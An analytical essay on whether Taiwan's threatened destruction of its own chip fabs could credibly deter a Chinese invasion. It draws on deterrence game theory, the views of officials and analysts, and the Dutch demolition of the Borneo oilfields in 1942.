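# Threats by states to destroy their own key industries: what makes them credible

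## What a self-destruction threat is, and where the idea stands

A self-destruction threat is a promise by one state (the defender) to ruin an industrial asset of its own if another state (the attacker) attacks or coerces it. Such threats are part of deterrence theory, the study of how one state can dissuade another from an action by changing the consequences the other expects. The best-known case is Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced computer chips and which China claims as its own territory. Since 2021, some strategists have argued that Taiwan should promise to destroy its chip factories if China invades.

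A self-destruction threat is hard to believe because the state making it would not want to carry it out. The threat is meant to prevent an invasion. Once an invasion has begun, deterrence has failed, and a defender that wrecked its factories would lose its most valuable industry on top of the damage from the war and cut off the friendly countries that buy from it. An attacker can follow this reasoning and may conclude that the defender will not go through with it. But if the attacker did believe the threat, it might never invade, and the factories would keep running.

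### Credibility, punishment and denial

Credibility is how likely the attacker thinks it is that the defender will carry out the threat, so a bluff can be highly credible and a sincere threat not credible at all. For an attacker who weighs losses by their probability, a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 counts the same as a certain loss of 10. A huge threat that the attacker doubts may therefore deter about as well as a modest one it fully believes.

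Deterrence theorists, following the political scientist Glenn Snyder's 1959 work, distinguish two ways of discouraging an attack. Deterrence by punishment threatens consequences that would harm the attacker even if the attack succeeded, such as sanctions that begin the day after the capital falls. Deterrence by denial makes the attack unlikely to achieve its aim or win the prize, for example by laying mines off a landing beach.

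Destroying a chip plant can work as both denial and punishment. It denies the attacker a working industry, which matters only if the attacker wants the plants and could run them. It also punishes an attacker whose economy depends on the plant's chips, provided the attacker cannot soon get them elsewhere. McKinney and Harris (2021) classed the proposal as punishment in *Broken Nest*, the article that made it well known. In *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, McKinney (2024) described the policy as "threatening to deny to the PRC [People's Republic of China] something it values".

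Some of the dispute over the proposal comes from confusing its two halves. David Sacks, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in May 2023, objected that China's wish to control Taiwan is older than the chip industry and would be just as strong if the island were poor and agrarian. This is a fair point against the denial half. Harris and McKinney had already answered a version of it in a reply to critics in Taiwan News. They wrote that they had never claimed China wants Taiwan for its semiconductors. They had argued that China's economy had come to depend on the chips and that Taiwan could use this dependence as leverage.

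Sacks's second objection, that a leadership that chooses war will already have accepted the economic costs, is harder to answer. McKinney replies that Beijing has wanted unification for 75 years without invading, so costs have evidently mattered. They have, but this does not show how much the loss of chips matters compared with other costs. McKinney himself puts the gain in deterrence "on the margin" and calls it hard to measure.

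### Four ways to lose a chip plant

Press reports about "blowing up" Taiwan's chip plants tend to mix four different things.

In a declared threat, the defender says publicly that it will destroy the plants if a specified event occurs. Strictly speaking, only a declared threat is a self-destruction threat.

A quiet plan is one that a state prepares but does not announce. It may keep the plants out of an invader's hands, but it can deter an attacker only if the attacker suspects it exists. In October 2022 Bloomberg's *No need to blow up TSMC in China war* reported that American war-gaming had considered evacuating Taiwan's chip engineers, but described the exercise as purely hypothetical. Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said that his military's war games contained no such scenario, according to Taiwan News. A plan that both governments play down in public can add little to the credibility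 of a threat, even if the plan exists.

In destruction by an ally, a third state destroys the defender's industry. A few American politicians and officials have spoken in favour of this, including the congressman Seth Moulton, as Taiwan News reported, and Elbridge Colby, whose posts are collected in Asia Business Daily's *'TSMC Chotohwa Strategy' Growing Geopolitical Risks Amid US-China Conflict*. The ally's incentives differ from the defender's because the industry belongs to another country.

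The fighting itself could damage the plants without anyone ordering it. Mark Liu, then chairman of Taiwan's largest chipmaker, said in August 2022 that an invasion would leave its factories "non-operable" (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC 'non-operable' if China invades Taiwan*, 2022). This possibility matters for the other three because the attacker will compare any threat with what the war would do to the plants anyway. If Liu is right, an invasion would already stop the industry, and the threat adds only that it would never restart. McKinney accepts this. When critics objected that deliberate destruction would lock in the worst outcome, he replied that this was the purpose, because an invader who might someday restart the plants still has something to hope for.

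### The plants, the machines and the company

A fab is a factory that makes semiconductor chips by building them up in layers on silicon discs, over hundreds of steps. The finest circuits require an EUV machine, a lithography tool that prints patterns with extreme-ultraviolet light. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes these machines. McKinney treats them as central because China had none of its own and relied increasingly on chips that others made with them. The 2021 article referred to destroying "facilities", while his 2024 account refers to machinery, a narrower target that an occupier without access to ASML would still find very hard to replace.

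TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, owns the most important Taiwanese fabs. It is a contract manufacturer, which means it makes chips that other firms design. Its customers include the designers of the processors on which developers train and run large AI systems, and those processors need the most advanced manufacturing available. An interruption at TSMC would therefore restrict the world's supply of new compute, meaning the chips and data centres behind AI, more directly than an industrial accident almost anywhere else.

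In early 2026 Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, said that Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, in an interview for Fox News' *Taiwan 'will not escalate, but will not yield' to Chinese intimidation*. An Agence France-Presse report from late 2025, carried by TRT World, gave Taiwan more than half of all chips and nearly all of the most advanced. Both figures are for Taiwan as a whole rather than TSMC, although no other Taiwanese firm manufactures at the leading edge. Neither source defines "most advanced", and a foreign minister seeking support has good reason to choose a definition that makes the share larger. The figures are good enough to establish dependence but not to support precise calculations.

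Taiwan's loss would be on a different scale. Shih Jun-ji, an economist and former vice premier, gave the figures in his 2025 lecture *地緣政治與晶片策略* ("Geopolitics and Chip Strategy"). TSMC's market value was NT$35.92 trillion, or 43% of Taiwan's stock market, while national output in 2024 was NT$25.55 trillion. The comparison with output is imperfect because market value is a stock and output is a flow. Shih's tax figures give a sounder comparison, since TSMC paid NT$233.4 billion of Taiwan's NT$1.08 trillion in business income tax, more than a fifth of the total. Destroying TSMC would therefore damage the government's own budget and the savings of a great many citizens.

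Some chip production is also moving to the United States. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wants 40% of leading-edge manufacturing in the country before the administration leaves office. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called moving 40% of the island's capacity "impossible", according to a Reuters report cited in Evertiq's *Taiwan pushes back on US calls to relocate semiconductor capacity* (2026). In July 2026 the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said the United States was unlikely to match TSMC's capacity in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026). Two weeks later TSMC announced a further US$100 billion of American investment. As advanced capacity in Arizona grows, destroying a fab in Taiwan would do less harm to the rest of the world, but whether it would do less harm to China depends on whether anyone would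 sell China the Arizona chips.

### From the silicon shield to the broken nest

The proposal grew out of an older, more reassuring idea. In September 2000 Craig Addison wrote in the *International Herald Tribune* that a "silicon shield" protected Taiwan from China. McKinney summarises the idea as chips being to Taiwan what oil was to Kuwait, a resource so important that the United States would intervene to protect it. Oil helped bring an American-led army to Kuwait in 1991, but only after Iraq had invaded, so the comparison is less reassuring than it sounds.

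In later versions, China also had its own reason not to attack. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, told American television in October 2022 that China would not attack because TSMC is there, as the Taipei Times (2022) reported. The older meaning is still in use. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, uses the term for an effort to make Taiwanese chips so indispensable that Washington must try to protect the island, and he warns Americans not to fall for it. In every version, Taiwan only has to keep making chips.

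Jared McKinney, who teaches strategy at the US Air Force's Air University, and Peter Harris, a political scientist at Colorado State University, asked for much more in a November 2021 article in *Parameters*, the US Army War College's quarterly. They argued that China could probably take Taiwan even if the United States intervened, so deterrence by denial, which relied on American forces being able to stop an invasion, was losing credibility. Part of their evidence is thin. An unnamed Chinese analyst with naval connections told them that China aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 to respond. But many analysts agreed on the general trend, and McKinney and Harris concluded from it that deterrence should rely on a form of punishment that did not require Washington to threaten a great-power war.

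The title comes from a Chinese proverb that no egg can stay whole beneath a broken nest. McKinney and Harris proposed the chip threat as one part of a package. Taiwan would buy weapons for resisting a landing and prepare its people to resist under occupation. It would threaten a "targeted scorched-earth strategy" against TSMC's plants, and even against chip plants on the mainland. The United States and its allies would plan with Taipei to evacuate Taiwan's chip engineers, and would announce in advance that they would take them in. Washington would also organise sanctions beforehand, with South Korea and others joining a ban on chip exports to China. It might also signal that an invasion would free Japan, South Korea and Australia to build nuclear weapons.

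McKinney and Harris's case for the chip threat is mostly about timing. They argued that losing TSMC would halt China's high-tech industries in the middle of a war effort and do damage that outlasted the war by years, citing a figure that only 6% of the semiconductors China used in 2020 were produced domestically. This would be dangerous for a ruling party that bases its legitimacy on growth and order. They also claimed a precedent, saying that Sweden had made a similar threat about its iron mines during the Second World War.

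The other half of the package was reassurance, which summaries of the article often omit. McKinney and Harris wrote of China's "cost of restraint", meaning what Beijing loses by not attacking, which rises as Taiwan seems to move toward permanent separation. To lower it, they wanted the United States to restate that Taiwan's status is undetermined and that Washington had no plans to support independence, while still opposing any use of force. This reassurance makes the threat more effective, because if Beijing expects to lose Taiwan whatever it does, the prospect of also losing the fabs gives it much less reason to wait.

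The article discusses credibility only briefly. It says Chinese leaders "must absolutely believe" that the industry would be destroyed, and suggests two ways to convince them. Taiwan's leaders could state publicly that they would never let the industry fall into an adversary's hands, and an automatic mechanism "might be designed" to act once an invasion was confirmed. The article does not discuss who would confirm it. A month later, on the journal's podcast, McKinney no longer treated the mechanism as optional and said the strategy needed a Taiwanese device that would automatically wreck the foundries' equipment. He added that engineers mattered more than machines for any rebuilding, which was why the strategy included evacuating them.

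Two of the article's claims are open to challenge. McKinney and Harris write that Taiwan can ensure it never has to carry out the threats only by making them credible. But credible threats sometimes fail, and the defender then faces the choice it had hoped to avoid. McKinney and Harris also defend the cost by noting that a war between the United States and China would hurt the Taiwanese far more than the loss of their chip industry. That is true, but threatening the fabs does not rule out such a war, so Taiwan could suffer both. They do concede that none of the punishments would suffice alone and that their strategy means accepting a likely Chinese conquest if deterrence fails.

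In a 2024 essay, written after Beijing had denounced the proposal, McKinney traces it to the silicon shield and to *The Dark Forest*, a novel by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin in the series that began with *The Three-Body Problem*. In the story, an alien civilisation sets out to invade Earth. Any world whose position becomes known can expect others to destroy it, so humanity can deter the invaders by threatening to broadcast the location of both planets, which would doom both. McKinney asked whether anyone could make such a threat credibly, and whether Taiwan could make a threat with the same structure.

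The two threats are alike in that carrying out either one would harm both sides, but Taiwan would have far more to lose by following through, and Beijing would know it. The people of Earth expect the invasion itself to wipe them out, so they would lose little by broadcasting that they were not about to lose anyway. The Taiwanese would go on living on an occupied island, without the industry that had supported them. Harris and McKinney came close to making this point in their reply to critics, when they granted that deterrence is especially difficult where following through would seriously harm the side making the threat, and asked whether Taiwan had the willpower.

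### What Taiwan's government has said

Officials in Taipei have rejected the idea several times. On 12 October 2022 Chen Ming-tong, head of the National Security Bureau, told legislators that nobody needed to destroy TSMC. He said the company depends on equipment and components from abroad, including ASML's machines, so foreign suppliers could stop its production by withholding them, even if China controlled it.

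Chen was making a denial argument without the self-harm. He argued that TSMC's plants would be worthless to an invader, who would therefore have no reason to seize them. McKinney thinks that such statements work "almost as invitations to take TSMC", because Chinese engineers would in time get the plants to a good enough standard, as they had with an older generation of lithography. The two men may be talking about different periods, since Chen's point is strongest for the first years after an invasion and McKinney's for the decade after that.

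In May 2023 Chiu, the defence minister, responded to Moulton by saying that the armed forces were there to defend Taiwan's people, materials and strategic resources, and would not tolerate anyone bombing any facility on the island. In January 2025 Lin, the foreign minister, said he would never agree to blowing up TSMC, according to Cofacts, a Taiwanese crowd-sourced fact-checking service. According to a newspaper headline that Cofacts cites, he added that the decision was not for other countries to make.

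All three men were answering questions about what Americans might do. Chen explained why the United States had no need to act, Chiu spoke of what "they" might want to bomb, and Lin's headline concerns other countries. None of them said explicitly what Taiwan itself would do with the plants if it were about to lose a war. This probably reflects the question each man was asked rather than deliberate ambiguity, and Chiu's description of the army's duty points fairly clearly towards protecting the plants.

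Officials have since spoken about deterrence in general and about chips in general, but have not combined the two into a threat. Chiu's successor, Wellington Koo, said in May 2025 that China must understand that the costs of war outweigh the gains, as the Taipei Times (2025) reported. This sounds like deterrence by punishment, but he was talking about combat readiness. In March 2026 he spoke of making Beijing's "assessment of a successful invasion very low", according to The Straits Times' *China poses pressing threat; deterrence needed to avert invasion, Taiwan says*, which is denial in the ordinary military sense. The deputy foreign minister, Francois Wu, told Agence France-Presse in late 2025 that Taiwan would try to keep its most advanced technology at home and remain "indispensable", and that the best way to protect the chip industry was to "prevent the war". After TSMC's new American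 investment in July 2026, the cabinet repeated the promise about advanced technology, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026) reported. This promise restates the silicon shield as industrial policy, and the shield depends on the world expecting the plants to keep running.

No government, including Taiwan's, appears to have publicly adopted a self-destruction threat over chips. McKinney came closest to claiming otherwise when he wrote in 2024 that Taiwan's authorities and ASML "appear to have adopted" a modified version of his idea. He cited a press report that ASML could disable its machines remotely, and remarks from which he inferred that Taiwan's new technology minister had such a use in mind. The minister may have meant to send a signal, but neither he nor the officials who have spoken since have publicly said what would lead to the machines being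 disabled, so this is closer to a quiet plan than to a threat.

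## The defender's choice once an attack has begun

If Taiwan made the threat and China invaded anyway, the government in Taipei would have to decide whether to destroy the factories that were still standing. The threat's ability to deter an invasion depends largely on what Beijing expects Taipei to do at that point.

### The order of moves

A game theorist would describe the situation as a game with three moves:

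1. The defender announces that it will destroy the asset if the attacker invades.
2. The attacker invades or stays out.
3. If the attacker has invaded, the defender destroys the asset or leaves it standing.

If the attacker most wants to capture the plants intact, but would rather stay out than invade and find them in ruins, its decision to invade depends on whether it expects the defender to destroy them at the third move. An attacker who would rather have a ruined island than none will ignore the threat, however credible it is.

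Before deciding whether to invade, the attacker reasons backward from what the defender would want to do after an invasion. The defender gave up nothing by making its earlier threat, and the threat doesn't change what it would want by then, so the attacker disregards it. If the defender would rather keep its plants once invaded, the attacker invades.

This test is called subgame perfection, and the German economist Reinhard Selten introduced it in 1965. It rules out a kind of bluff that a weaker test, Nash equilibrium, allows. Suppose the defender plans to destroy its factories if attacked, and the attacker plans to stay out. These plans form a Nash equilibrium because neither side can do better by changing its own plan alone. The defender loses nothing by planning to destroy the factories, since no attack comes and it never has to do so. Subgame perfection requires each side's plan to be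 its best choice at every point the game could reach, including points that the plans themselves keep it from reaching. The defender's plan fails this requirement if, once attacked, it would rather keep the factories.

So an attacker will normally believe the threat only if destroying the industry would be the defender's better choice when the time comes to carry it out. A commitment device could also make the threat believable by taking that choice away. Anger could too, since people do not always choose by consequences. Reputation explains why people carry out many other threats that hurt them, but it gives a state less reason to do so here, because a state that has just lost its territory will have few later threats that it needs others to believe.

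### When destroying pays

Whether destruction is the better choice depends on five quantities. The example values are invented, and only their sizes relative to one another matter.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| c | The chance that the defender loses the territory | varies |
| V | The asset's value to the defender if it holds out | 100 |
| v | What the defender's people keep from an intact asset under occupation | 20 |
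| D | What it is worth to the defender to deny the asset to the occupier | 60 |
| R | The harm from reprisals for destroying it | 15 |

If the defender leaves the asset standing, it can expect (1 − c)V + cv: the full value if it holds out, and the smaller value if it loses. If it destroys the asset, it can expect c(D − R), because denial and reprisals matter only if an occupier arrives. The loss of the territory itself appears on neither side, on the assumption that it is equally likely either way. Destroying is better when

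c(D − R) > (1 − c)V + cv

and collecting the terms in c gives

c > V / (V + D − R − v).

A probability cannot exceed 1, so the defender can meet this condition only if D is greater than R + v. Even a defender certain of defeat will destroy the asset only if the benefit it sees in denying it to the attacker outweighs the combined harm of reprisals and lost livelihoods.

With the example values, the threshold chance of defeat is 100/125, or 0.8. If the chance of defeat is 0.5, leaving the plants alone is worth 60 and destroying them is worth 22.5. At 0.9, leaving them alone is worth 28 and destroying them is worth 40.5, so the defender should destroy them. If the value of denial is halved to 30, the threshold becomes 100/95, which is more than 1, so destroying the plants is never the better choice. Even a defender certain to lose would get 20 from leaving them alone and 15 from destroying them.

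### Believable, but perhaps too late

The threat becomes more believable as the defender's position gets worse. A threat to destroy the plants when they are about to be lost can pass the test of backward reasoning, but a threat to destroy them if the enemy attacks fails it. This counts against the mechanism McKinney and Harris suggested, which would act once an invasion was confirmed. At that moment the landing might still fail, and the defender would have most to lose from destroying the plants.

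Advocates of the chip threat could answer that, given their view of the military balance, the chance of defeat would be high from the first day. That pessimism makes the threat more believable, but no government in Taipei can easily express it in public. If the government tells its citizens that the island can hold out, it gives Beijing a reason to think that Taiwan would keep the plants.

The formula also assumes the defender must choose now or never, when a real defender can wait. Suppose defeat is 90% likely and the defender can hold off until the outcome is clear. Waiting preserves the 100 in the one case in ten where it holds out, an average gain of 10. The risk is that the attacker reaches the plants first, leaving the defender with 20 instead of 45. This can happen only in the nine cases in ten where the defender loses, so the average loss is at most 22.5. Waiting is the better choice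 unless a losing defender has more than about a 44% chance of being overrun before it can act. A sensible defender would delay well past the 0.8 threshold, and an attacker who understood this would concentrate on arriving quickly.

### What the terms stand for

The more useful a captured plant would be to the occupier, the more the defender gains by destroying it, but the more its own people usually lose. If Chen Ming-tong, the Taiwanese security chief, is right that foreign suppliers could stop production under occupation, wrecking a fab would deny China little. The fab would also employ few people and pay little tax, but reprisals alone would be enough to make destruction a mistake. If McKinney is right that Chinese engineers would eventually get the plants running, destruction would deny China more, but it would also take wages from Taiwanese workers and leave the island with less to rebuild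 around after the war. The decision depends only on the difference between the gain and the loss, which does not necessarily grow when the plant is more useful.

It is also unclear why people who had already lost their country would care much about denying the factories to the attacker. Much of the benefit would go to others. Asia Times reported that Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, warned in 2022 that if China held the factories intact, it would have a stronger monopoly over chips than OPEC has over oil. He said he did not think the United States would ever allow that. Washington therefore has a much stronger reason to want the plants destroyed than an electrician in Hsinchu, where TSMC has its headquarters.

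The defender could also use intact plants to bargain. Asia Times objected to the scorched-earth idea partly because Taiwan's leaders would lose a powerful bargaining tool with both Washington and Beijing. The plants could still be useful in bargaining after troops landed, since a government negotiating a ceasefire or a surrender might offer them intact in return for an amnesty or some self-rule. In the example, terms worth an extra 10 would raise the threshold from 0.8 to 0.87, and terms worth an extra 25 would remove the case for destruction altogether. An occupier would offer such terms only if it thought the defender might otherwise wreck the plants, so here a believable threat gives the defender a reason not to carry it out.

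The prospect of liberation gives Taiwan reasons both to destroy its chip industry and to preserve it. Denying the occupier chips could help allies retake the island, but if the industry were left intact, its owners could recover it after liberation. Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, stress the case for preserving it. They argue that Taiwan would feel the loss even after a successful counter-offensive, and point to Japan, whose chip industry declined in the 1990s and has struggled to recover since. They add that the United States would have less practical reason to launch a counter-offensive for an island without its fabs.

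A government in exile would weigh destruction differently from the people it left behind. Its members would not depend on the plants for work, would be out of reach of most reprisals, and would need the goodwill of allies who want to keep the chips from China. In the case where denial is worth 30 and destruction is never worthwhile, the threshold is impossible to meet. If the decision-makers give no weight to reprisals or to livelihoods under occupation, it falls to 100/130, or about 0.77. The same facts can therefore lead to opposite decisions, depending on who is deciding and where they expect to live.

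The calculation also changes if the defender could later repair the damage. Yadav and Reason think that selectively disabling important equipment would be more credible than demolition, and the condition helps to explain why. If a defender that held out could recover half the plant's value, it would be risking only 50, and the threshold would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. This helps only if the occupier cannot make the same repairs, and it does not help a defender that places too little value on denial to begin with.

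### Would it hurt Taiwan more than China?

Patrick Mendis and Hon-Min Yau, a professor at Taiwan's National Defense University, made the fullest case against the proposal in The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* They argued that destroying the industry could hurt Taiwan more than China, because it would undermine Taiwan's political and economic survival while China could look for chips elsewhere. They wrote that a deterrent normally holds the enemy's assets hostage, not one's own. They also doubted that wrecking the plants could stop an invasion already under way.

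Once an attack has begun, Taiwan has to compare how it would fare if it destroyed the plants with how it would fare if it didn't. It might lose far more than China and still prefer destruction, if it expected to lose the plants anyway and cared enough about who got them. The objection that Taiwan would lose more than China is stronger as an argument that denying China the plants would achieve little. If Samsung or China's own firms could soon fill the gap, Taiwan would be giving up a great deal to cause a temporary inconvenience. Timothy Rich, whom Asia Times cites, wrote in 2021 that the setback for China might be temporary. Whether it would be depends on how far Chinese chipmaking has advanced by the time of the war.

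Mendis and Yau's more damaging point is that Taiwan's armed forces would need advanced chips to build missiles during the war. If they are right, destroying the plants would raise the chance of defeat, which the formula treats as fixed. The effect would be larger in a longer war, because a chip takes months to make and then has to be built into a weapon.

Yadav and Reason give two more reasons why it might: the weaker American motive to intervene and the effect on morale. They accept that destruction could become a symbol of defiance, but they think it could also break the public's will, especially if Beijing claimed that it had tried to save the industry while "separatists" wrecked it.

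Even a small effect of this kind would matter, because the territory is worth much more than the factories. Suppose the defender's people value remaining free at 1,000 on the scale used above, ten times the value of the plants. With defeat 90% likely, destroying the plants was better than keeping them by 12.5. If destruction raised the chance of defeat by two percentage points, the added expected loss would be 20, and keeping the plants would become the better choice. Destruction could instead make defeat less likely if ruined plants gave the attacker a reason to stop, but Yadav and Reason expect them to do little or nothing to dissuade China once it has invaded. The risk of making defeat more likely is the strongest argument for keeping the plants until defeat is practically certain.

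In their reply to critics in Taiwan News, McKinney and Harris wrote that two Taiwanese chip executives already expected an invasion to cause incidental "disruption", and that the proposal merely replaced this with certain "destruction". They also repeated their argument that a war between China and the United States would hurt the Taiwanese more than losing the foundries.

This is a reasonable defence of making the threat, if the threat would prevent the war, but it does not show that Taiwan would carry it out. By the third move the war has started, and the harm it does is the same whatever happens to the plants. The fighting has already done more harm than destroying the plants would, but that does not give the government a reason to destroy them.

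Expecting war to damage the plants anyway does not make the order easier to give, either. Suppose the fighting has an even chance of wrecking them whatever anyone decides. That halves their value to the defender, but it also halves their value under occupation and the value of denying them. If reprisals for deliberate destruction stay the same, the threshold rises from 0.8 to 0.91, because the defender would be risking punishment for destroying plants that the war might have wrecked anyway.

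### The Borneo oilfields, January 1942

The Dutch faced this choice in January 1942, when Japan was invading the Dutch East Indies (now Indonesia), largely to get its oil. Japanese forces landed on Tarakan, a small island off north-eastern Borneo with about 700 oil wells, on 11 January and took it the next day. They found the oilfields mostly destroyed. *A Grave Loss* (1942), in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, relayed a report that the occupiers would get no oil for at least six months, and that some experts expected a much longer delay.

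The next target was Balikpapan, a refinery town and port further down the coast that produced up to a million tons of oil a year. The Dutch had never expected to hold it against a serious attack. A postwar account in the Dutch military journal Militaire Spectator described the small detachment posted there in 1924 as wholly inadequate for its task. By 1942 the garrison had grown to about 1,100 troops, but about 6,600 Japanese troops were approaching. The garrison had orders to delay them long enough for demolition teams to destroy the installations, then retreat inland and fight as guerrillas. In the terms used above, the officers knew that the chance of defeat was close to 1.

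The Japanese commanders had orders to prevent the destruction if they could. They planned to drop paratroopers on Balikpapan, but gave up the plan because the captured airfield at Tarakan was not ready in time. On 16 January they also sent two captured Dutch captains, Gerard Reinderhoff and Anton Colijn, towards the town by boat with an ultimatum. In one account the Japanese threatened to execute every Dutchman if the garrison destroyed the oilfields, and in another they threatened swift reprisals against defenders and civilians.

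The two captains got free of their escort, and a Dutch flying boat took them to the garrison commander, Cornelis van den Hoogenband, on 20 January. He immediately ordered the demolition of the wells, the refinery and the port. By that night the fires were visible more than 100 kilometres away. The demolition teams had started work two days before the ultimatum arrived, so it hurried them at most, though some accounts conclude that it had the opposite of its intended effect.

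The plan allowed three hours for the destruction at Balikpapan, but an exercise had shown that the work would take much longer, and it ended up taking days. A commander who had waited for the landing would have left much of it undone. Van den Hoogenband could act early because he had almost no chance of holding the town and so gave up little by not waiting. A defender with a real chance of winning would give up much more by acting early.

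The destruction did not stop the invasion. Ashburton Guardian's *Already Destroyed* (1942) reported that officials in Batavia, the colonial capital, announced on 22 January that all the wells and installations at Balikpapan had been destroyed. Japanese troops began landing the following night. Their fleet was already at sea, and they also wanted the harbour and the airfield for their advance on Java. This supports Mendis and Yau's doubt about halting an attack that has begun, but it is only weak evidence on whether an earlier threat could have prevented one.

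The reprisals came a month later, on 23 February, when Japanese soldiers took their captives to the beach, beheaded two civil servants, drove the others into the sea and shot them. The victims included prisoners of war, hospital patients and three priests. One count puts the number rounded up at just under 80, but Joseph Van Amstel, a Dutch sailor who had escaped by disguising himself as an islander, told the war crimes tribunal in Tokyo that about 100 people died. He said that the Japanese killed them because the Dutch had not handed over the refinery intact, according to the Gisborne Herald's *Japanese Massacre* (1946). Japanese forces had also killed 215 Dutch prisoners at Tarakan, but this is weaker evidence of a reprisal for the oil, because the loss of two minesweepers in the battle gave them another motive for revenge.

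Few of the people who died on the beach had any part in the decision. The Dutch flew out Reinderhoff, Colijn and many of the engineers to protect them from reprisals, and van den Hoogenband himself later reached Java. Some of the demolition workers fared worse. Of 87 Europeans who had to leave overland, 41 survived, and Japanese troops killed some of those they caught. The R in the formula may therefore be much smaller for the officer who gives the order than for the population. The commander at Balikpapan went ahead with the demolition despite an explicit warning of mass killing.

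The massacre is also a reason not to rely too heavily on backward reasoning. Killing the prisoners could not bring the refinery back, so an attacker considering only what it could still gain at Balikpapan would have had no reason to do it. The Japanese may have wanted to frighten defenders elsewhere, or they may just have wanted revenge. A defender might also destroy its own industry for similar reasons, even when it should not do so under the condition derived above.

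Japanese crews nevertheless had the Balikpapan fields running again by June 1942, about five months after the demolition, which was close to the minimum that the press had predicted for Tarakan. Output may not yet have returned to its pre-war level. The refinery then supplied Japanese forces in the south-west Pacific until Allied bombers began attacking it in August 1943. Even if the Dutch had handed the refinery over intact, hoping to recover it after liberation, their own allies would probably have wrecked it first.

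A chip plant would be much harder to restore than an oil field. The oil in Borneo stayed in the ground, and Japan could repair the wells and stills without anyone's permission, whereas China could not replace EUV machines without ASML. Destroying Taiwan's chip plants would therefore deny an occupier more than destroying Borneo's oil facilities did. The defender would also lose more, because the Dutch could expect the oil to still be there if they returned.

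The Dutch were also destroying an industry in a colony. Balikpapan's oil company employed up to 7,000 local workers and about 100 Europeans. The colonial authorities did not answer to the local workers, and the Dutch government was already in exile in London. Those making the decision could give very little weight to what the local population would lose under occupation. Taiwan's elected government would be deciding about the livelihoods of its own voters, so Dutch readiness to destroy the oilfields is weak evidence that it would do the same.

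## What the attacker must believe and value

Whether a state's threat to destroy its own industry deters an attacker depends on what the attacker values as well as what it believes. An attacker that fully believes the threat may still invade if it wants the territory more than it fears losing the industry.

### The attacker's threshold

Three quantities describe what the attacker stands to gain or lose by invading, compared with staying out. The example values are again invented.

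| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| N | The net gain from conquest, leaving the industry aside | 2 |
| C | The further gain from capturing the industry intact | 3 |
| L | The loss if the industry is destroyed | 7 |

N is what remains after subtracting the costs of the war, including sanctions and the risk of defeat. N also includes the value of escaping a status quo that the attacker dislikes, so it can rise even when nothing about the war has changed.

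Let p be the chance, in the attacker's eyes, that an invasion ends with the industry destroyed. Invading then brings N + C with probability 1 − p, and N − L with probability p. The average is

N + (1 − p)C − pL

and the attacker stays out if this is less than zero, which happens when

p > (N + C) / (C + L).

With the example values, the threshold is 5/10, or 0.5, so an attacker that thinks destruction more likely than not will stay out. If N is 8 instead of 2, the threshold is 11/10, and no threat can work because p cannot exceed 1. The threat can deter only if N is less than L. If N stays at 2 but L falls to 4, the threshold rises to 5/7, or about 0.71, so the threat deters only an attacker that is much surer the defender will follow through.

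The attacker estimates p by judging how likely the defender is to try to destroy the plants and how likely the attempt is to succeed before troops arrive. Suppose Beijing saw a 70% chance that Taipei would give the order and a 60% chance that its people would then destroy the plants in time. p would be only 42%, too low to deter China from invading.

A larger C also makes deterrence harder, as long as the threat can work at all, because an attacker that values the plants more will accept worse odds of getting them. If capturing the plants were worth 8 instead of 3, the threshold would rise from 0.5 to 0.67.

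In the same example, an attacker that faces no threat invades whenever N is above −3, because capturing the plants makes up for a small loss on everything else. An attacker certain that the defender would destroy the plants invades only when N is above 7. A fully believed threat therefore changes the decision only when N is between −3 and 7, and a threat believed at 50% changes it only when N is between −3 and 2. Nobody outside Beijing knows N, but if it were equally likely to be anywhere from −50 to 50, a fully believed threat would have a 10% chance of preventing an invasion.

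### Does unification outweigh the chips?

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive*, David Sacks's main objection is that losing the industry would not stop an invasion, which amounts to saying that N is greater than L.

Eric Chan of the US Air Force came to a similar conclusion, arguing that the loss of the chip industry would be minor next to the economic damage any war across the strait would do to China. Roger Cliff, who studies the Chinese military at the US Army War College, agreed in a March 2022 podcast about McKinney and Harris's article. He pointed out that China exports more than US$600 billion of goods a year to the United States and Japan alone, and that this trade would probably stop.

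Comparing the loss of the chips with the total losses from a war is misleading, though, because N already includes those losses. Suppose Beijing values unification at 100 and expects to lose 98 in the war. A further loss of 7 is small next to 98, but it exceeds the net gain of 2, so it could change the decision. Chan would be right if Beijing's gains and losses were far from balanced, but heavy war losses don't show that they are. Cliff himself thought that anything that added to the attacker's losses would help deter the use of force, although he considered it foolish to rely on punishment alone.

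Cliff's doubts about measuring N at all are more serious. He argued that China already has almost every material benefit that unification would bring, since people, goods and investment crossed the strait with few restrictions. The remaining benefits are mostly symbolic, and an outsider cannot work out how much material loss a leader would accept for a symbol. He also objected to treating China as a single decision-maker. In his account, the Communist Party's legitimacy depends on raising living standards and on restoring China's place in the world, which includes recovering Taiwan. If the island seemed about to be lost permanently, leaders who feared for their own positions might accept almost any loss to prevent it. The relevant N and L would then be those of a few leaders, who might survive a chip shortage more easily than the loss of Taiwan. But a severe shortage would also threaten living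 standards, so even on Cliff's account they could not ignore it.

McKinney's account of the history weakens his reply that 75 years of Chinese restraint show that expected losses matter to China. He said in ChinaTalk's *Deterring a Taiwan Invasion* that from the mid-1950s until about 2004 a Chinese invasion could not have succeeded and would have sunk in the strait. McKinney and Harris likewise called China's past restraint "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes, in *Understanding the Deterrence Gap in the Taiwan Strait* (2024). If so, China's restraint for about fifty of the 75 years is evidence that it could not take Taiwan, and we can infer little from it about how China would weigh the loss of chips. The years since 2004 are a better test, but China also had its trade with Taiwan and the United States to lose, and Harris acknowledged in the same interview that "you never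 really know what is deterring an adversary".

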